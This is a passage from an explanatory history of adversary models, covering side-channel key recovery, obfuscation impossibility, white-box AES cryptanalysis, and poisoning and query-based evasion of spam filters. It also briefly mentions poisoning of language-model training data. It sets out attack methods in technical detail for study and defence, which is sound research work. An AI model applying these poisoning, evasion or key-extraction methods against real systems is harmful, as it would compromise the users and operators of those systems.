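The statement names no algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods. They do exclude NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Outsiders can't tell which other schemes have proofs that rely on a weakened assumption. If the findings made the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem easy in the groups people use, the reduction for ElGamal would remain a correct theorem. An attacker's advantage would still be at most 2δ, but δ could now be close to 1, so the bound would rule nothing out. If the findings cut the work of solving the problem from, say, 2¹¹² steps to 2⁹⁰, the guarantee would shrink by the same factor. If they concern some other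 problem, ElGamal's guarantee is unchanged.

In each of these cases, the mistaken belief was that no fast algorithm existed for the hard problem. The only support for that belief was that many capable people had looked for one and failed. The adversary model does not need to change, because it already allowed for undiscovered algorithms.

Outsiders had more evidence to examine in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a version of the widely used cipher AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, since it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK and anyone can check that the code recovers keys. The claimed speed-up against AES takes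 much more effort to confirm.

Kerckhoffs wanted the secret to be something users could replace quickly, such as a key. Replacing a hardness assumption takes longer because it means replacing the scheme in every program that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had scheduled that work for several years out and now intend to finish it in the first half of 2027. Messages recorded before the switch will still depend on the old assumption.

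## When the attacker holds the program, 1996–2007

In the security games of the 1980s and 1990s, the challenger answers the attacker's requests, and the attacker learns nothing else about the computation. A real computer also takes time and draws power to compute each answer. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues recall in *Introduction to differential power analysis* (2011) that designers traditionally assumed a device would expose nothing beyond its specified inputs and outputs. In 1996, Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker could recover an entire private key by timing the computer that used it.

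### Reading a key from a clock

To decrypt a message in ElGamal or RSA, the receiver takes a number that an eavesdropper can see and raises it to a secret power. Software commonly does this by working through the bits of the secret exponent. It multiplies the running result by the visible number if the bit is 1, skips the multiplication if the bit is 0, and squares the result before moving to the next bit. The ElGamal receiver in the previous section has the secret exponent 6, or 110 in binary, and receives the number 16. Starting from 1 and working modulo 23, the computer multiplies to get 16, squares to get 3, multiplies to get 2, squares to get 4, and skips the last multiplication. The result, 4, is the mask that hides the message.

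The total time might seem to reveal only how many bits are 1. Kocher's attack recovers each bit separately, because the time for a multiplication also depends slightly on the numbers multiplied. The attacker records many ciphertexts, notes how long the computer takes over each, and knows how the software works. Once the attacker knows the first few bits of the exponent, the rest follow one at a time:

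1. For every recorded ciphertext, the attacker repeats the known part of the calculation and works out how long the next step would take if the next bit were 1, and how long if it were 0.
2. The attacker subtracts each set of predictions from the measured totals.
3. The right predictions account for part of the variation in the totals, so subtracting them makes the totals vary less. Wrong predictions add unrelated variation.
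4. The attacker keeps the better guess and reuses the same recordings for the next bit.

The difference in variance between a right and a wrong guess is small. If 127 steps contribute equally to the variance, subtracting one correct step leaves 126 shares and subtracting one incorrect step leaves 128. Kocher calculated that 250 timings would be enough to pick the right guess about 84% of the time. On a 120 MHz Pentium running a standard toolkit, the right guess gave the lower variance in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5%. An attacker can also recover from mistakes, since after a wrong bit no later guess reduces the variance.

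Adding random delays only raises the number of timings the attacker needs. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough to break a device whose running times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Delays with a standard deviation of one second raise that number to 10 million, which is more than most attackers could collect but a small safety margin by cryptographic standards. Kocher's preferred defence, blinding, multiplies the ciphertext by a random factor before decryption and removes its effect afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which numbers the computer is multiplying and can't predict the times. In RSA, multiplying a ciphertext also multiplies the message inside it. Blinding relies on this property, which Bleichenbacher's attack also exploited.

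In 2003, researchers extracted a 1024-bit RSA key from a server over a network in two hours, using about a million queries. Attackers who could measure power consumption needed far fewer operations. *Resistance against Differential Power Analysis* (1999) reports that 1,000 encryptions were enough to recover a key for DES, then the standard cipher. Fixing one leak often left another. OpenSSL's programmers later wrote RSA code meant to take the same time whatever the key, but Yarom, Genkin and Heninger, in *CacheBleed*, recovered 4096-bit keys from it after 16,000 operations. Their program ran on the same processor as the RSA code and detected tiny delays when both used the same part of the processor's fast memory.

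### Putting leakage into the model

Engineers could fix each side channel as attackers found it, but the proofs would still assume an attacker who could not measure timing. In *Physically Observable Cryptography*, Micali and Reyzin (2004) proposed a general model in which the attacker also receives information leaked by the physical computation. They assumed that only computation leaks, so stored data stays hidden until a program uses it. In *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage*, Kalai and Chen (2011) contrasted this assumption with models in which anything in memory can leak, and distinguished a single leak from one that recurs as the system runs.

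In many of these models, the attacker chooses a function and receives its output on the secret data, up to a fixed number of bits. A scheme might tolerate a single leak of 100 bits from a 1,000-bit key. But if 100 bits leak at every decryption, ten decryptions can reveal the whole key, so a scheme that withstands repeated leaks has to keep changing the key while it runs. *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Kalai and Reyzin, 2019) describes schemes that provably resist some side channels. Someone still has to measure a particular chip to establish that it leaks no more than the model allows.

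### Can a published program remain a black box?

A customer who attacks a vendor's software has much more than timings to work with, because he has the whole program and can stop it, inspect its memory and change it. Vendors therefore scramble, or obfuscate, their code, hoping that customers can run it without learning how it works. Diffie and Hellman had suggested in 1976 that scrambling might even yield public-key encryption, if someone could publish an encryption program so confusing that nobody could work out from it how to decrypt.

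Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, made this hope precise. An obfuscator *O* turns a program *P* into a program *O*(*P*) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. It has the virtual black box property if, for every efficient attacker *A* who reads *O*(*P*), there is an efficient simulator *S* that can only query *P* and does almost as well:

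|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ = 1]| is negligible.

The attacker here outputs one bit, such as a guess at some property of *P*. Barak and colleagues chose this weak requirement because more demanding versions are immediately impossible to meet. An attacker who may output anything can output *O*(*P*) itself, which is a working copy of the program, and for many functions no feasible number of queries can produce such a copy.

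Even the one-bit version is impossible in general. The proof starts with two programs that share two random 128-bit strings, α and β:

- *C* returns β if its input is α, and returns 128 zeros for every other input.
- *D* takes another program as its input and runs it on α for a limited number of steps. It returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who holds both programs feeds *C* into *D* and gets 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled them, because the attacker only has to run the code. Feeding *D* a program *Z* that returns zeros for every input gives 0 instead, unless β happens to be all zeros, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸.

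An attacker limited to queries cannot tell the two situations apart, because the attacker knows neither α nor β. A query to *C* returns something other than zeros only if it is α, and a query to *D* returns 1 only if it is a program that outputs β on input α. With *q* queries, the chance of success is about *q*/2¹²⁸, or about one in 10²⁰ for a billion queries a second over a century. Any simulator must therefore output 1 almost equally often in both situations, while the attacker with the code, whichever obfuscator produced it, outputs 1 in one of them and almost never in the other.

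To get a single program with the same defect, Barak and colleagues combine *C* and *D* into one program with an extra input bit that selects which of them to run. The attacker sets the bit each way to recover both programs, then feeds one into the other. Circuits accept inputs of only one fixed length, so the scrambled *C* may be too long to fit into *D*. For circuits, Barak and colleagues therefore use a version of *D* that helps its user test a larger program without revealing α to anyone who only queries it.

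The full theorem extends the result beyond a single bit. For some programs, anyone can reconstruct the original source code from any equivalent program, although queries reveal essentially nothing about a secret inside the original. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time. Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption and signature schemes that meet the standard definitions of security, yet anyone who holds a program that encrypts or signs with the key can recover it.

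They call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and some ordinary programs can still be hidden. A login program that accepts one password has a hidden point much like *C*, and it can store a scrambled value of the password instead of the password itself. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007), describe several proofs that such programs can be obfuscated, each under its own assumptions. They also propose a weaker goal for programs in general, that the published version should reveal no more than any other program of similar size for the same function. The impossibility proof does not apply to this goal, but the goal offers little protection when every program for the function reveals the secret.

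The impossibility result also limits the leakage models. If an attacker may choose any efficient function of a program's entire internal state and see one bit of its output, that function can run the *D* half on the *C* half and report the answer. *How to Compute in the Presence of Leakage* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2012) therefore lets the attacker see a limited number of bits from each small step, but never a function of all the steps together. Under that restriction, its method can convert any program into a slower one that reveals no more than queries would, without special hardware or unproved assumptions. The method represents each secret bit by two strings, a key and a ciphertext, and no step exposes both to the attacker's chosen function. The secret bit is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd.

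### When queries are as good as the program

The proof requires a function that an efficient attacker cannot reconstruct exactly from queries. If an attacker could, holding a program for the function would reveal nothing more about it. Barak and colleagues point out that obfuscation would then be trivial, since the owner could rebuild the program from queries alone and publish the rebuilt version.

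The spam filter from the first section is such a function if it returns its score. The message (0, 0) scores −10, (1, 0) scores −7 and (0, 1) scores −6. Subtracting the first score from the other two gives the weights 3 and 4, so the attacker has the whole formula after three queries. Publishing the filter would still help an attacker limited to two queries.

If the filter returns only "delivered" or "flagged", the attacker can search for the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. The boundary is at *a* = 10/3 for messages with no links and at *b* = 2.5 for messages with no suspicious words. More queries give closer estimates of these points but never exact values. Because the scores 3*a* + 4*b* − 10 and 6*a* + 8*b* − 20 flag the same messages, labels can't show which one the filter uses, though an attacker holding the program could see it. Attackers have since used queries to copy neural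 networks too, though this takes much more work.

The strongest kind of obfuscation requires that someone who can only query the function can produce something indistinguishable from the published program. In *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation*, Saxena and Wyseur (2008) prove that this is possible only for functions that can be learned, at least approximately, from queries. For every other family of functions, some contrived scheme is secure when the attacker can only query the function but insecure when the attacker holds any program for it.

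An approximate copy may be wrong on the input that matters most. A program that always returns zeros agrees with *C* on all but one of its 2¹²⁸ inputs, and the impossibility proof depends entirely on that one input.

### White-box AES

Pay-television companies needed protection before the theory was settled, because their decryption software ran on customers' own machines. A customer with an ordinary debugging tool could read the key from memory and publish it. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) called this the white-box attack context and distinguished it from black-box attacks and from "gray" ones such as timing and power analysis. They knew of the impossibility theorem but not whether it applied to ciphers like AES. They doubted that any perfect long-term defence existed, and wanted protection that would last long enough to be commercially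 useful.

In principle, a single table could list the encrypted form of every possible 16-byte block under one key. Anyone holding the table could use it only as a black box, but it would take up about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. Chow and colleagues approximated it with many small tables. Each replaces a step *X* of the cipher with *G* ∘ *X* ∘ *F*⁻¹, which undoes a secret scrambling *F* of the input, applies the step, and scrambles the result with *G*. The next table first undoes *G*, so the scramblings cancel from table to table. The program's input and output also stay scrambled, which makes the code harder to lift out and use elsewhere.

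The tables filled 770,048 bytes and each encryption needed 3,104 lookups, compared with 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations for an ordinary fast version. As evidence of security, Chow and colleagues estimated how many combinations of scramblings could have produced a given table. Even the weakest type of table had about 2⁴⁸ possible combinations, and they saw no clear way for an attacker to tell which was right.

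Two years later, three researchers at France Télécom found a way around that search. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, studied groups of tables that together carry out part of a round, one of the cipher's ten repeated stages. They vary one input byte, hold three others fixed, and record one output byte. Changing one of the fixed bytes gives a second function of the same input. Applying the inverse of one function and then the other cancels everything on the input side, including the key, and leaves

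*Q*(*Q*⁻¹(*x*) ⊕ β),

where *Q* is the secret scrambling of the output and β is an unknown constant. From the 256 functions of this form, the attacker recovers the non-linear part of *Q*, and equations linking the output bytes supply the rest. Three consecutive rounds reveal the full 128-bit key, after fewer than 2³⁰ steps and with negligible memory. The number of possible scramblings had been as poor a guide to the work as the number of keys was for Shannon's substitution cipher.

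Later designers have not done much better in public contests. Wikipedia's *White box cryptography* reports that attackers broke all 97 programs entered in a 2021 competition within two days each. In 2024 they broke all 47 entries, though the strongest lasted almost five days. Both contests used a signature scheme instead of AES. Resisting attack for a few days can be enough if the vendor replaces the key every week, but a design meant to protect a key for years needs other protection, such as tamper-resistant hardware.

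### Does openness help attackers more than defenders?

These attacks show what someone who holds a program can do, but the program's defenders can read it too. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle whether publishing a system makes it safer. Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, publishing a system makes no difference to its security.

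Suppose a large program contains many bugs, and a random test triggers a given bug with a small probability ε. After *t* tests, with every discovered bug fixed, that bug survives with probability about e^(−εt). Anderson's model says that in a large, well-tested system the number of bugs with rates near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. With *K* as the constant of proportionality, the chance that the next test finds a security failure is

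∫ ε · (*K*/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = *K*/*t*.

Doubling the testing halves the failure rate. Now close the system, so that without the source code every bug is λ times harder to find. An attacker's test triggers a bug with probability ε/λ, but the defenders' tests were weaker by the same factor and left more bugs in place:

∫ (ε/λ) · (*K*/ε) · e^(−εt/λ) dε = *K*/*t*.

The λ cancels. For example, with *K* = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing at one test an hour, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw in the open system. In the closed system, the defenders' testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours with the source, but the attacker also works at a fifth of the speed and so again needs about 10,000 hours.

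A vendor who tests with the source and then withholds it from attackers does better at first, with a failure rate of *K*/(λ*t*). Anderson expected this advantage to disappear quickly, because dozens of staff test with the source while tens of thousands of outside users test without it.

Anderson's later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, sets out the theorem's conditions and how they fail. The theorem assumes there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, and the table covers its other main assumptions.

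| Ideal condition | How it fails | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing has gone on long enough to reach *K*/*t* | Somebody publishes a new type of attack | Attackers can check open code for it sooner |
| Defenders fix bugs as soon as they find them | IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time users reported them, and customers delay updates | Attackers use flaws that already have a fix |
| Vendors want to fix bugs | Firms protect their image or rush to market, and governments may want flaws kept quiet for a while | Closed systems can stay vulnerable until someone forces a repair |
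| Bugs are independent | After the first published attacks on bank PIN processors, researchers soon found many more | Long-obscure systems can fail suddenly |
| Initial code quality is equal | Programmers may take more care when others will read their work | Open systems may start with a lower *K* |
| Nobody adds code | Vendors keep adding features | The system that grows faster becomes less reliable |
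| Testers are equally effective | Hostile testers find more than paid ones, and users of open systems may report bugs better | Either side may gain |
| Testers search at random | Volunteers avoid dull code such as device drivers, where a government might concentrate | Attackers of open systems may gain |

Anderson's comparison of Windows and GNU/Linux suggests that these failures matter. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so with equal *K* and equally effective testing it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. But both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that better code or better testing helped Linux compensate for having fewer users, though the figures can't show which.

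An attacker can have a large advantage over a defender even if open and closed systems are equally secure. Consider a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker finds one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours removes about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 0.1%.

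The theorem also assumes that defenders can remove flaws one at a time. In the spam filter, the escaping message (2.8, 0.4) lies on a boundary that extends in both directions. Changing the constant from −10 to −9.9 catches that message, but a spammer who knows the new formula can get past it by moving the message another 0.02.

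## The first adversary models for learning algorithms, 1985–2012

Unlike an encryption program, a spam filter that learns from incoming mail changes in response to spammers' messages, because they are among its training examples. In 1985, more than a decade before learned spam filters became common, computer scientists began to study how much damage an attacker can do through training examples.

### How many bad examples a learner can survive

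In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of learning, now known as probably approximately correct learning. An unknown rule, the target, labels each input positive or negative. The learner receives random examples with correct labels and must produce its own rule. A learning algorithm succeeds if its rule very probably has an error rate below some chosen *e*, whatever the target is and however often each kind of input occurs.

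A year later Valiant added malicious errors, where each example the learner requests has a fixed chance of coming from an attacker. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which Kearns and Li first presented in 1988, works out how large that chance can be before learning fails. Their attacker knows the target and the learner's internal state, has unlimited computing power, and can submit any input, so it is limited only in the share of examples it supplies.

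Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below *e* if the attacker controls a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) or more of the examples. For *e* = 0.10, that is one example in eleven, or about 9.1%. The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner but need different rules.

Four kinds of mail are enough to show how it works. Lottery offers are always spam and personal letters are always good. In situation A, invoices are spam and newsletters are good, and in situation B it is the other way round. Whichever of the two is spam makes up 10% of the genuine spam, and the other makes up 10% of the genuine good mail. In situation A the attacker plants newsletters labelled as spam and invoices labelled as good. In situation B the attacker does the reverse. On average, eleven examples labelled as spam then contain the following:

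| | Lottery offers | Invoices | Newsletters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 9 genuine | 1 genuine | 1 planted |
| Situation B | 9 genuine | 1 planted | 1 genuine |

The learner can't distinguish the examples the attacker planted from the real ones, and the examples labelled as good also match across the two situations, so it produces the same rules with the same probabilities in both. To get its error below 10% in situation A, a rule must flag invoices, because missing them means missing 10% of the spam. In situation B, it must deliver them. No rule can do both, so the learner fails at least half the time in at least one of the situations.

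In general, the two situations look alike when the planted share β equals the genuine share (1 − β)*e*, which gives β = *e*/(1 + *e*). An attacker with a larger share can behave honestly some of the time.

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit holds no matter how many examples the learner collects. It also proves that when the attacker's share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of *e*/Δ² examples. For *e* = 0.10, that expression is 1,000 at one percentage point below the limit and 100,000 at a tenth of a point.

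The proof assumes that a rule always gives the same input the same label. Kearns and Li say that their results also cover randomized rules, but this proof doesn't. A filter that flags half of all invoices and half of all newsletters at random has an error of only 5% in both situations. The proof also works against such filters if the disputed kinds of mail are twice as common, and the limit then becomes 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*), or about 16.7%.

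The limit is low because the attacker chooses the examples. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had shown that, for some families of rules, algorithms can cope with any rate of random label errors below one half. Kearns and Li could guarantee much less against a malicious attacker. A rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample is good enough if the attacker's share is below *e*/4, though finding such a rule may take impractically long. Learners that see only one kind of example can tolerate even less. For example, if the possible rules join conditions on *n* yes-or-no features with "and", a learner trained on spam alone can tolerate a share of less than *e*/(*n* − 1), which is under 0.1% for 101 features and *e* = 0.10.

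Valiant's attacker can corrupt only the examples that chance selects. In a harsher model, called nasty noise, the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared the two models for efficient algorithms. They found that the comparison differs dramatically between algorithms that must handle every distribution of inputs and algorithms that need to handle only one fixed distribution.

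### Poisoning a working spam filter

The theorem describes the best that any learner can do, and a particular program may do far worse. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their attacker sends messages that the victim later uses to train the filter. The attacker writes the text but not the headers, and the victim always labels the messages as spam. The attacker aims to make the filter misclassify so much legitimate mail that the victim switches it off.

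SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score between 0 and 1. If the training set has *S* spam messages and *H* good ones, of which *S*(*w*) and *H*(*w*) contain the word, the raw score is

*P*(*w*) = *H* · *S*(*w*) / (*H* · *S*(*w*) + *S* · *H*(*w*)).

The filter pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value and combines the scores of the most informative words into one score for the whole message. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as good, those above 0.15 and up to 0.9 as "unsure", and those above 0.9 as spam.

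In a training set of 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in ten good messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. If the victim then trains on 101 attack messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.91. Under the same attack, the score of a word that occurs in 1,000 good messages and 100 spam messages rises only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack therefore works mainly by raising the scores of the less common words in the victim's mail.

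Adding one word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, so the best attack message contains every word that good mail might use. The researchers approximated this message with a 98,568-word English dictionary and with the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron, and tested it on messages it had not seen. When 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of the good mail.

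Kearns and Li's results imply that an attacker who controls 1% of the examples can prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error below about 1%. They also imply that a slow but careful learner could keep its error near 4% if some rule available to it sorts all the mail correctly. SpamBayes did far worse against a weaker attacker who could not choose the labels, so much of the damage probably came from the way SpamBayes learns.

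The 1% figure also understates the attack's size. Nelson and colleagues note that 204 Usenet messages, or 2%, contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so 1% supplied roughly three quarters of the words in the training set. A defender who capped each sender's words instead of messages would have stopped this attacker early.

A spammer who knows more can use shorter messages. In a focused attack, for example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. The researchers picked 20 random good messages as targets and added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise sharply, while those of the other words fall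 only slightly.

One of the two defences the team also tried, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains small filters with and without each new message and discards the message if it does too much harm. In tests on 50 messages, each dictionary message reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, and each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. However, the researchers had not designed those dictionary messages to evade RONI, and an adaptive attacker could try spreading the words over many messages so that each does less harm. RONI also failed against focused attacks, which target a message that has not yet arrived.

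The other defence recalculates the cut-offs for "good" and "spam" from the training data. It stopped the filter from labelling good mail as spam, but the filter then labelled almost all the real spam "unsure", even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the messages.

On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested adopting RONI anyway, to stop the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, reported that he already did something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand. Attackers have since poisoned the training data of language models, which are trained on text from far more strangers than a mail filter is.

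### A game with a fully informed spammer

Most spammers disguise their messages to get past a trained filter rather than tamper with its training data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game between a spammer and the owner of a filter. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for every spam delivered and loses one point for every innocent word added to it. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words occurred independently. The spammer finds the disguise that gets past the filter with the smallest loss of points, and uses it if that loss is less than the gain.

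The owner then reverses this calculation with a modified filter. For each incoming message, the filter identifies the spam messages that the spammer could have turned into it and adds up their probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 good ones.

| Filter | Spam | Spam missed | Good mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 94 | 2 |
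| Ordinary | Disguised with added words | 481 | 2 |
| Modified | Disguised with added words | 93 | 0 |

The attack defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the modified filter restored all the lost performance. But that recovery depends on the spammer doing exactly what the filter's owner expects. If disguising a message would have been worthwhile for the spammer, the modified filter assigns zero probability to the spammer sending it undisguised, so a plain lottery offer could get through because it looks too much like spam. Dalvi and colleagues note that the modified filter also stops flagging good messages that happen to resemble plain spam.

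Cryptographers would not consider such a defence secure, because Katz and Lindell's principle rules out assuming a particular attacker strategy. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take several turns, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The filter came to treat innocent words as suspicious once the spammer had used them, then as innocent again after the spammer dropped them.

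### Counting the queries

Dalvi's spammer knows the filter's parameters. Lowd and Meek considered this unrealistic, and in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) they gave the attacker only black-box access. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it delivers, and can submit any other message to see whether the filter flags it. Every change to the ideal spam has a cost. Lowd and Meek measured a filter's vulnerability by how many queries the attacker needs to find a message that gets through at close to the lowest possible cost. A class of filters counts as easy to attack if that number grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

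The two-feature filter with the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 10 is easy to attack in this sense. The spammer starts from (0, 0), which the filter delivers, and runs the halving search from the previous section along each axis, between 0 and 8. Narrowing the range for *a* from 8 to less than 0.01 takes ten queries, because 8/2¹⁰ is about 0.008, and *b* takes another ten.

The reciprocals of the two boundary points, 3.33 and 2.5, are 0.3 and 0.4, which have the same 3-to-4 ratio as the hidden weights. The spammer now knows the filter's whole rule, which flags a message when 0.3*a* + 0.4*b* is greater than 1.

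To be safe, the spammer uses the last delivered point on each axis, 3.328 and 2.5, and moves (4, 2) by the shortest path to the line between them. The new point, about (2.797, 0.399), scores −0.013 and gets through. The move has length 2.003, while an attacker who knows the parameters needs a move of length 2. Keeping them secret therefore made the spammer send 20 queries and move the point about 0.1% farther. Ten more queries per axis would make the estimate about a thousand times finer.

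Lowd and Meek proved that a similar search works for every linear classifier with continuous features if the attacker's cost is a weighted sum of the changes to the features. The lowest-cost evasion then changes only the feature with the largest classifier weight relative to its cost.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder for the attacker, who can't move gradually towards the boundary. Even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The attacker can still find a message that needs at most twice the fewest possible changes. Starting from the delivered message, the attacker keeps undoing differences from the ideal spam, or replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still delivers the result. If some other message got through with fewer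 than half as many changes, its most helpful change would do more than the two least helpful changes in the current message, so the attacker could still replace two changes with one.

Some filters are less exposed to queries. Lowd and Meek describe one that delivers only two of all possible messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other, which the attacker would prefer to send, only by luck or exhaustive search, but someone who has the filter's program may be able to read it there. The hidden input α in the proof that obfuscation is impossible protects its program from queries in the same way.

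Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. Both filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The attacker could add or remove only words on a given list, and Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list. The table gives medians.

| Attacker's word list | Naive Bayes: words changed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words changed | Maximum entropy: queries |
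|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

No successful attack needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. The figures exclude 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the classification. A quarter of a million test messages would be hard to send to one mailbox unnoticed. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer messages.

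### Evasion without copying the filter

The 20-query attack first reconstructs the filter and then finds the best disguise. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) showed that the first step is unnecessary for classifiers in which either the flagged inputs or the delivered inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear filters qualify, and so does an intrusion detector that accepts only network traffic within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

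Suppose the flagged region is convex and the cost is the sum of the changes. The messages that cost at most *C* form a diamond around the ideal spam, with two corners for each feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the filter flags them all, it also flags everything inside the diamond, because the region is convex, so every successful disguise costs more than *C*. If the filter delivers one, the attacker has a disguise that costs *C*. The attacker then adjusts *C* and repeats.

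If the attacker knows at the start that the cheapest disguise costs between 1 and 8, the number of rounds needed to get within 1% of it is

log₂(log₂ 8 / log₂ 1.01) ≈ 7.7,

rounded up to 8. With 1,000 features and 2,000 corners, that is at most 16,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also found a faster version, and proved that in the worst case every method needs at least as many queries as there are features. Reconstructing a general convex boundary, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Evading such a classifier can therefore be far easier than copying it.

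The result depends on how the attacker measures distance. With straight-line distance, the diamond becomes a ball. A ball has no corners, so the attacker may need exponentially many queries to check that the filter flags everything in it. If the delivered region is convex instead, a randomised method works for both measures.

Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values. Around the message (4, 2), the first corner that gets past the two-feature filter is (4, −0.5), the impossible message from the first section. The regions that neural networks assign to a class also need not be convex, so later query attacks on them lacked this guarantee.

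### Sorting the attacks

By the mid-2000s, researchers used "attack" for activities as different as planting training examples and swapping words for synonyms. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed sorting attacks along three axes. They developed the scheme further in *The security of machine learning* (2010).

The first axis is influence, which separates causative attacks, now called poisoning, from exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished model and include evasion. The second is the type of security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, and an availability attack gets so many harmless ones rejected that the system stops being useful. The third axis, which the table omits, is specificity. It runs from targeted attacks on one input to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any of a broad class of errors. Combining the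 extremes of the three axes gives eight kinds of attack.

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: good mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless messages that use the words of a spam planned for later | Send SpamBayes a dictionary |
| **Exploratory** | Disguise a spam with innocent words | Send spam in the victim's name, so that angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

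For the first cell, Barreno and colleagues give the example of a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" An attacker can first send a harmless question made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If a filter based only on which words occur learns to accept the question, it will also accept the pitch. The SpamBayes attacks belong in the second cell; the dictionary attack is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted.

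The influence axis also determines the order of moves. In both kinds of attack, the defender first chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker responds knowing that choice, as in Shannon's two-move game between a cipher designer and a codebreaker. In an exploratory attack, the attacker can affect only the inputs that the trained model receives. In a causative attack, the attacker can also affect the training data, and so influences the model before trying to evade it.

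The taxonomy has no axis for what the attacker knows, which Barreno and colleagues treated separately, in the spirit of Kerckhoffs. In 2006 they assumed that everyone knows the learning algorithm, and doubted that keeping the training data secret would help much, because an attacker usually has a fair idea of what it contains. In 2010 they added that they would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate him.

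Under these labels, a spammer makes an exploratory integrity attack whether they read the weights 3 and 4 in the filter's code or find their ratio with 20 queries. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues kept the term "exploratory" but divided attacks on trained models into white-box and black-box attacks. They also added confidentiality as a goal, for attackers who want the model itself or its training data.

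## Open-system attacks on neural networks, from 2013

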